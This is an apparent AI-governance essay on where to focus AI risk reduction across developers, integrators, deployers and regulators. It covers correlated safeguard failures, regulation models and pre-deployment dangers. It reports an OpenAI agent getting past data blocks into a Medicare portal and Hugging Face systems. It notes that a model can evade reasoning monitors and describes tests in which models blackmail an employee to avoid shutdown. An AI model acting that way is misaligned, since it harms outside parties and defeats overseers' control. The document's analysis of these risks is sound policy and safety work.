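The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can't Export-Control the Future* (2026), compares AI governance to fraud prevention, much as BlueDot does. Kristian Stout wrote the paper in July, days after the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3. The White House said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training on its outputs, and the US treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Stout replied that the alleged offence involved fraudulent access to an API and export-controlled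 chips, and that restricting open weights would address neither. Whoever runs the API can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests, and so may be able to prevent abuse most cheaply.

Stout's aims differ from BlueDot's, however. Stout wants to preserve competition and open models, abandon export controls, and avoid rules that protect established American companies. Stout also makes a safety argument, that cheap local models could detect phishing on billions of devices, but expects companies to improve their own security faster than legislation could. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these concerns about restrictions, but they regard chip controls as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, and they favour legal duties to report harmful incidents.

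Stout's examples don't fit the slogan very well either. The API that Moonshot allegedly abused belonged to Anthropic, a frontier developer. Stout also cites the Hugging Face attack and wants the laboratories to secure themselves better. Both examples support working on developers after training, and the second supports doing so before release.

The difference in aims matters most if a government adopts only half the slogan, dropping its rules on development without adding any on use. That would achieve much of what Stout argues for, but would leave someone who wanted to reduce risk worse off than before. Supporters of the safety version therefore have reason to ask what the new controls on use will be before they help remove the old ones on development.

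### Three different actors

Deployers, integrators and regulators can do different things to reduce risk. For example, a hospital that buys an AI agent to read patients' records and order medicine is a deployer. It knows which patient is a child who could die from a dose suitable for most adults, and it can decide which wards use the agent. But it may lack the skill or motive to check the agent's orders.

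The software company that built the agent is the integrator. It decides whether the agent can place an order or only draft one for a doctor to sign, and how many records the agent can open. These limits hold even if the underlying model makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The hospital can usually change them only as far as the company allows. The company can improve them for all its customers at once, but it doesn't know the patients.

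A regulator can require the company to include an approval step and the hospital to use it, although the regulator knows neither the patients nor the code. These requirements also apply to organisations in its jurisdiction that would never have taken such steps voluntarily.

That power also makes it harder to include regulators in the case for working downstream. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want control at the lowest level possible, and they rank governments as the most centralised level, above model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. A badly designed rule can affect every hospital at once, just as a flaw in a popular model can. Narayanan and Kapoor warn, for example, against labelling all AI in insurance as high-risk, because some of it makes important decisions about people and some only reads scanned documents. They also warn that rules which blur the line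 between developers and deployers could make a developer responsible for uses it cannot foresee.

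## The case for acting at both ends of the chain

Some people think it is a mistake to choose between the two ends of the chain because each depends on the other. A hospital can't judge an AI agent properly without knowing what the developer tested, and the developer can't know that the hospital will let the agent order medicine. Work at one end can make work at the other more useful, but it can also give people at the other end an excuse to do less.

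### Two layers of protection

Engineers call several layers of protection "defence in depth". As with the three services in the payment analogy, its value depends on whether the layers miss different things. Suppose a developer's safeguards and an integrator's safeguards each stop 90% of attempts to do harm. If the two fail independently, 1% of attempts get through both (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on exactly the same attempts, 10% get through.

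This argument supports having both layers, but not splitting effort equally between them. As long as the layers are independent, halving either failure rate halves what gets through (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%). Effort should therefore go where the next halving is easiest, which may be at a bank that has barely started rather than at a developer with a large safety team.

The multiplication also applies only to risks that must pass through both layers, so it doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its models or the misuse of open-weight models on private machines.

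### Why safeguards fail together

The most obvious reason both layers might fail together is that they use the same model. If a bank builds an agent on a model and has the same model check the agent's actions, a trick that works on the agent will probably work on the checker too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that when one model writes, defends and tests software, a flaw it tends to overlook can survive all three stages.

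Using different models helps only partly, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models may therefore strengthen each layer while making the two layers less independent.

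Asking many models and taking a vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. (Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since a vote also gives weak models as much weight as strong ones.)

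Exam questions are only a rough guide to safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards directly on 560 proposed actions by AI agents that a good safeguard should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. When Yang paired an AI judge with fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in the text, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. Nobody in this test was trying to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker would search for actions that get past both, so miss rates in real use could be higher.

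These results support acting at both ends, provided the two ends do different things. For example, a developer's refusal training and a bank's fixed limit on payments fail for different reasons. But the bank gains much less from a monitoring tool that runs on the same model as its agent.

Developers face the same problem within training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven alignment techniques (ways of giving a model the aims its makers intend) against seven conditions under which they might fail. They concluded that three of the cheapest techniques, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising extra layers because both work so differently from training.

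Safeguards against sexual images made without the subject's consent show how varied the layers can be. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on an April 2024 workshop, assigns a task to almost everyone involved. Developers can screen the training data, and hosting platforms can act against models tailored to make such images. App developers can add detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media companies can limit the spread. If a filter misses an image, a user might still report it. But Partnership on AI also warns that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities can go unmet.

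### Companies that modify other people's models

An integrator can also weaken the developer's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what governments should do about anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model. Anderljung also led the 2023 paper that made the case for regulating frontier developers.

Modifying a model can weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident, or make it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied, such as teaching a model to use tools, improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. A developer's tests may therefore understate what its model can do after others modify it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verified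 cases of harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce, though harm is hard to trace back to a modification.

Neither end can manage this risk alone. The integrator may not know how the developer built the model, or notice that a change has damaged its safeguards. The developer can't foresee every change. Williams and colleagues discuss three policies, each with a serious weakness:

- Regulate the companies that modify models. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But there are thousands of these companies. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023 alone. Start-ups would struggle with the costs, regulators would struggle to enforce the rules, and some companies wouldn't have enough access to the model to find the risks.
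- Make developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. They could vet customers, watch how customers fine-tune hosted models, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. But many such measures are impractical for open-weight models, and the regulator still couldn't act against the company that made the change. Developers might also protect themselves by banning useful modifications or by monitoring customers heavily.
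- Add no new rules, but publish voluntary guidance or clarify when injured people can sue. This keeps regulation narrow. But companies can ignore guidance, and lawsuits come after the harm, when a victim may find it hard to prove who was careless.

They recommend using these policies in stages. Governments should publish guidance in any case. When they regulate developers, they should require them to consider how others might modify their models. They should then watch for harm and, if necessary, add duties for the few integrators who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on developers will be necessary, and say only that rules on integrators may be. They want action at both ends, but with most of the burden on developers at first. (They assume from the outset that governments will regulate developers, so they don't compare this with regulating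 integrators alone.)

The later rules they sketch would cover an integrator only if the original model was already regulated. Even then, the rules would apply only if the integrator had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the developer. A covered integrator would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

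The two sets of duties complement each other. A developer could produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An integrator could then show that its changes stay within the limits of that case, which takes much less work than making a new one. This works only if the developer has made the original case and shares enough of it.

Aviation has a similar arrangement, which Williams and colleagues describe in an appendix. A company that adds new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes get lighter treatment. One difference is that regulators can inspect an aircraft, while someone can modify a downloaded model in private.

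That difference makes the plan better suited to companies that understand what they have changed and want to obey the law. A criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model won't register, so protection against private misuse depends almost entirely on what the developer did before publishing the weights. An honest company that unknowingly weakens a model's safeguards could also fall outside the plan.

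### How a rule at one end can weaken the other

Rules for integrators could also make developers less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, explore this with a mathematical model of one developer and one integrator, who act in turn:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.
2. The companies agree on how to share the product's revenue. The developer gets a share d, and the integrator gets the rest.
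3. The developer raises safety from 0 to b₀, at a cost of c₀ × b₀².
4. The integrator raises safety from b₀ to b₁, at a cost of c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)².
5. The product earns r × b₁, so a safer product earns more.

Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

- Developer: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²
- Integrator: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. For example, if d is 0.5, r is 4, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1, each company receives 2 for every unit of final safety.

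The integrator moves last. If it adds an amount x of safety, it gains 2x and pays x², so its most profitable choice is x = 1, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it expects final safety of b₀ + 1 and a payoff of 2 × (b₀ + 1) − b₀², which is highest when b₀ = 1. Without any rules, final safety is therefore 2, and each company earns 3.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the integrator alone, which is below the product's current safety of 2. The developer can now earn more by doing nothing. Without the floor, doing nothing would have led to a final safety of 1 and earned the developer only 2. With the floor, the integrator has to reach 1.6 by itself, and it stays in the market because it still makes a small profit (3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64). The developer gets 3.2 at no cost, up from 3, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

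Adding a floor of 1 for the developer removes this option. The developer raises safety to 1, the integrator adds another 1 as before, and final safety returns to 2.

| Floors | b₀ | Final safety, b₁ | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrator 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer 1, integrator 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer 2, integrator 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

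In the last row, higher floors at both ends double safety and make both companies better off. The companies can't reach this result just by promising it to each other. Once the developer had invested enough to reach 2, the integrator would do better to stop at 3 than to continue to 4. The developer would expect this and invest less. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

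In this example, a floor on the integrator alone reduces safety only if it lies between 1.5 and 2. If the floor is below 1.5, the developer earns more by investing as before. A floor above 2 raises safety, but the developer makes the integrator pay for most of it. With a floor of 2.5, the developer invests just enough to keep the integrator in the market, and the integrator's profit falls to zero.

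### How far to trust the model

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these costs, for any fixed split of revenue that gives both companies something, some weak floor on the integrator backfires. But they also let the companies bargain over the split once they know the rules, which can change the result. If the companies faced the floor of 1.6 and chose the split with the highest combined payoff, they would give the developer just under 40%. The developer would then invest about 0.8, the integrator would add about 1.2, and final safety would stay at 2. Their combined payoff would be about 5.9, compared with 3.84 if they kept the equal split.

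Floors closer to the unregulated level can still backfire after bargaining, but the loss may be small. In the paper's example, safety is 0.5 without rules and falls to 0.49 under a floor of 0.49, while the developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%. The danger is greater if companies can't easily renegotiate, for instance because the developer sells to thousands of integrators at a standard price.

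The model also puts safety on a single scale, which assumes the integrator can replace whatever the developer leaves out. A hospital can require a doctor's approval for each prescription, but it can't remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from an AI model. If the integrator couldn't make up for the developer's missing work, it would leave the market and the developer would earn nothing, so the developer would have less room to cut back. The single scale also hides changes in the type of protection. Two products might both score 1.6 even though one relies entirely on the integrator's filter and the other has two independent layers.

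Integrators in the model can only add safety or leave it unchanged. The model therefore excludes the problem that Williams and colleagues studied, in which a modification damages the developer's safeguards. A minimum safety standard for the developer can't guarantee a safe product if a later company can undo the developer's work.

Full compliance is another strong assumption. Suppose some integrators ignore the floor of 1.6 and add only their usual 1. A developer who does nothing then earns 3.2 from each integrator that complies but only 2 from each that doesn't. Since investing would earn it 3, doing nothing pays better only if more than five in six integrators comply. Patchy enforcement could therefore keep the rule from backfiring, because the developer can't count on integrators to make up the difference. But a rule that many integrators ignore wouldn't achieve much either.

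Finally, the model assumes that customers pay for safety. They may pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but they have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a biological attack. Without rules, companies might do very little to prevent such harms, so there would be little voluntary effort for a weak rule to undermine.

The backfiring effect doesn't appear in a later model from Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which one developer sells to several competing companies. The developer invests in safety before bargaining over its fees, and safety costs follow the pattern researchers have observed when training models on more data. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to its simplified costs and lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum level of safety at either end increases investment in safety,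 although strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Neither paper measured how real companies respond to rules, so backfiring is a possibility to guard against, not an established effect. The two models' results are more similar for developers. In Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates. In the example above, the developer invests 1, although both companies would gain if it invested 2 and the integrator matched it. In both models, a demanding enough floor on the developer raises safety, so the case for including developers in any rules doesn't depend on whether weak rules for integrators backfire.

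Both models concern products that companies sell, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. They are most useful for deciding how to share responsibility for something like a hospital's AI agent. They are of little use when no integrator is involved, such as when a developer uses its own AI model internally or someone steals one.

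## How much danger arises before a model reaches a customer

Deployers can't prevent harm that begins before a model's release. The more such harm there is, the stronger the case for working on developers.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluator METR, warns that a powerful model can endanger people outside the company developing it even before release. When the paper appeared, many developers' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release. METR accepts that this approach can prevent harms such as criminals using a hosted model for hacking, and that it suits products that, like cars, mainly endanger their buyers. But METR prefers to compare powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must guard closely long before anyone puts them to use.

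*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. Developers and independent experts think AI could match or surpass human abilities by 2030. A system with new and dangerous abilities will therefore probably do its first real work on the developer's own network, when people have the least experience with it.

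A developer's own employees might misuse an unreleased model for ideological or practical reasons. METR also doubts that society wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI. Internal versions can lack the safeguards that customers get. METR's example is an image generator with no refusals, watermarks or filters. If people don't know that someone has such a tool, they have no reason to distrust the extremely realistic fakes it makes.

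### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has roughly the same access to it that anyone has to an open-weight model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies harm done with either stolen or released models as misuse.

METR points out that the risk of a model's weights being stolen is unusually hard to reverse. A developer can end outside misuse of a hosted model by withdrawing it, and misuse by its own staff by stopping internal use, but theft remains possible for as long as the company keeps the weights. Testing the model for dangerous abilities doesn't prevent theft, but it can show how much protection the weights need. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build anything more powerful.

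The likelihood of theft is hard to estimate. The LLaMA leak of 2023 is a poor guide, because Meta had chosen to send those weights to outside researchers. The leak showed how fast weights spread once they are out, but not how hard it would be to break into a developer that was trying to protect them.

Model weights can also be stolen after release. AWS, for example, holds copies of the models it hosts, so both its security and the developer's matter. But a hospital or bank that only sends requests to a hosted model never holds the weights, so it can't protect them.

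### Agents that act outside their task

METR's 2025 list also included agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. During internal use, or even during training, such an agent might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. The incidents of 2026 were much milder, but some began inside a developer.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved finding information about public spending on medicines. When an Australian source blocked the agent from some of the data, it got into an old portal belonging to the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached unpublished statistics. The portal held no patients' medical histories. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying, "The AI agent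 found a way around those blocks." Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that the incident appeared to be a significant escalation from similar ones in recent months.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach, which it found on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said it had spent the month between checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*.

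The attack on Hugging Face described earlier happened in July, after the Medicare breach but before it was discovered. OpenAI's agents got into systems that Hugging Face used to run its service.

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, the government had waited about 12 weeks from the breach itself. Faster warning is an improvement, but the monitoring did not stop the second agent from getting in.

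The new alarm is a deployment-time measure, even though no customer is involved. A developer that runs its own agents has to decide what they can access, who monitors them and when a person must approve their actions, much as a bank running an agent would. These incidents are therefore a good reason to work with developers, but less clearly a reason to work on training.

Monitoring has limits, though. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Google's safety documents as showing that the model can often evade a monitor that reads its written reasoning, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If models get better at evading monitors, developers will have to rely more on training or on restricting what their agents can access.

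OpenAI describes the Australian intrusions as attempts to look up answers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to escape human control. The accounts show that an agent can cause trouble outside the company that developed it before any customer has it, but they provide much less evidence about how likely an agent is to do something catastrophic.

### AI that helps to build its successors

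The third route is the use of AI to speed up AI research, which is less visible because nobody has to break into anything. Dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and everyone preparing for them has less time. The effect can compound, since better models make better research assistants. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

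The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on computing power, the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence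 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). Taken literally, this means the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI, instead of twice.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR also heard that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom contributed on its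 own, although METR saw signs that this could soon change.

The doubling could be an overestimate, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no major obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in that finding.

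The public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second is a serious reason for withholding them.

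That trust has some basis. METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, but it takes no payment from them and has contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

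Someone outside Anthropic could easily have missed the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that, judging only by released models, you can argue that the company's pace hasn't changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Deployers and regulators who study only released models may therefore be the last to learn that they have less time.

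### Google DeepMind's more reassuring answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of AI research at the company and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

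DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

The two assessments are closer than they appear. A 30% increase is at the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic, and six months of data may be too little to detect a modest acceleration, so a finding of "no significant speed-up" doesn't rule out some speed-up. The companies may also really differ, since they use AI in different ways and measure progress with different tests. DeepMind assessed itself, partly by surveying 12 senior leaders and specialists, while METR was an outsider with access to Anthropic's data.

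Google's leaders have since given different accounts of its progress toward recursive self-improvement. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company was "pretty far from the end state", while co-founder Sergey Brin said it was starting to enter that process, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. That interview, about how Google caught up with its rivals, is weaker evidence than the index, but it is more recent, so the October finding is a poor basis for assuming that nothing has changed.

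If METR is right about Anthropic, a delay before release now leaves a wider gap between what a developer has and what outsiders have seen. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026. At twice the old pace, a developer makes as much progress in four months as it once made in eight. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't reduce the risks from theft or internal use. If the developer's own agents run on the model in the meantime, those risks continue out of public view.

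### Four cases from 2026

The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions both began inside OpenAI. Two other cases from the same year began much further downstream.

In one case, people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic or a cloud host can refuse such requests or cut off the user. The word "could" matters because the requests alone may not show what someone is planning.

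The other is the strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

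| Case | Who ran the system | Stage | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Internal test | OpenAI; perhaps the Australian agency, with better security |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Internal test | OpenAI; perhaps Hugging Face, with better security |
| Claude and biological weapons | Anthropic or a cloud host, for outside users | Use after release | Anthropic or the host; later, perhaps, suppliers of biological materials |
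| School in Minab | The US military, with Palantir's software | Military operations | The military; whether Palantir or Anthropic could have is unclear |

Two of the four cases began before the system reached a customer, and neither had a deployer who could have stepped in. But the organisations under attack might have kept the agents out. Australia is investigating why its own systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, a failure that would have mattered just as much if the intruder had been a person. The internal cases therefore support work on developers and, to a lesser extent, the defence of likely targets, but not better monitoring of customers' chatbots.

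A developer can also act when outsiders are using its model, as Anthropic could in the biological case. At least three of the four cases were therefore partly within a developer's power to stop.

The strike in Minab was by far the deadliest of these cases, and it happened at the point of use. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a safer model might have made no difference, but a careful check of the target might have saved the children. Ranking these cases by the harm already done would put the deployer first. The argument for concentrating on internal risks depends on harm that hasn't happened yet.

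Four cases are too few to show what share of the danger arises at each stage, and they are not a random sample. The Medicare breach is public because OpenAI found it in its own records and reported it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that such reports are currently at their discretion, though Australia plans to make them compulsory. Other incidents inside developers may never have become public.

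Failures at deployers are probably even less visible. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions on Australian sites. Few hospitals could run a search like that. If an AI agent orders the wrong dose, the hospital may record a medical error without mentioning AI, or may not notice at all. A count of published incidents is therefore likely to overstate the share of everyday failures that developers are responsible for.

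The number of past catastrophes is weak evidence of how high or low the risk is. Suppose five developers had each used advanced agents internally for four years, a total of 20 company-years, without a catastrophe. Even if each company had a 14% chance of causing one each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore rule out only very high levels of risk, and most of it would describe weaker models than the ones in use now. It would also be consistent with a risk close to zero. Estimates of the danger inside developers have to rest mainly on what their systems can do, what those systems can access and how well they are monitored. Developers still hold much of that information.

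## Whether safety built in during training lasts downstream

A developer can deal directly with danger on its own network, but it has much less control over a hospital's AI agent or a model on a stranger's computer. There it has to rely on the model's training and any control over access it kept. The argument for focusing on developers depends on a fix made in training reaching every product built on the model. To do that, the fix has to work in settings the developer never tested and survive whatever other people do to the weights.

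### The same weights in a new setting

Safety training can fail to carry over even if nobody changes the model. Anthropic found this with its Claude 4 models in 2025, when it tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models responded by blackmailing the employee.

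*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's bad behavior in the dilemmas mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Outside the settings its safety training covered, the model seemed to fall back on expectations from pretraining, which includes plenty of science fiction about rogue AI. It also behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Deployers can create a similar gap whenever they give new tools to a model whose safety training consisted mostly of chats.

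The Anthropic researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
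| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with the reasoning explained | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks. These examples look nothing like the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before using it, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

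Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits. Anthropic used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Anyone who persuades a developer to fix a published failure should therefore ask for results on tests that the developer didn't train on.

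Anthropic also had some success with documents. Training a model on texts about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because that round used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, which is the problem that worries Christiano.

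### Conflicting results from other experiments

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour has also worked on models that Anthropic didn't build. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They trained two open-weight Qwen models on documents explaining the models' intended values before showing them examples of the right behaviour. In scenarios where an agent faces shutdown, misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in the other. An existing OpenAI method reduced it to 14% and 48% respectively.

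Li's team trained two identical models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The team then trained both models to express those preferences. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The reasons a developer gives for preferences can therefore affect a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training examples. Li's team did not test whether the safety gains would survive reinforcement learning.

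OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a related method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that adding texts about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining cut its bad choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers tested documents from the same project on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, a second on as many about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. Then they trained all three to reason, deliberately leaving out safety training.

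On questions resembling the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original study. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the difference mostly disappeared. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster later.

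These results may not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic combined documents explaining its constitution with other safety training, while OpenAI tested training on stories and articles about AI dilemmas on its own. Blackmail was also one of only two chat tests in OpenAI's experiment where the two sets of documents led to clearly different behaviour, and the good documents led to better behaviour on that test. Since blackmail is central to Anthropic's results too, Anthropic may have been measuring a behaviour that this kind of training is unusually good at changing.

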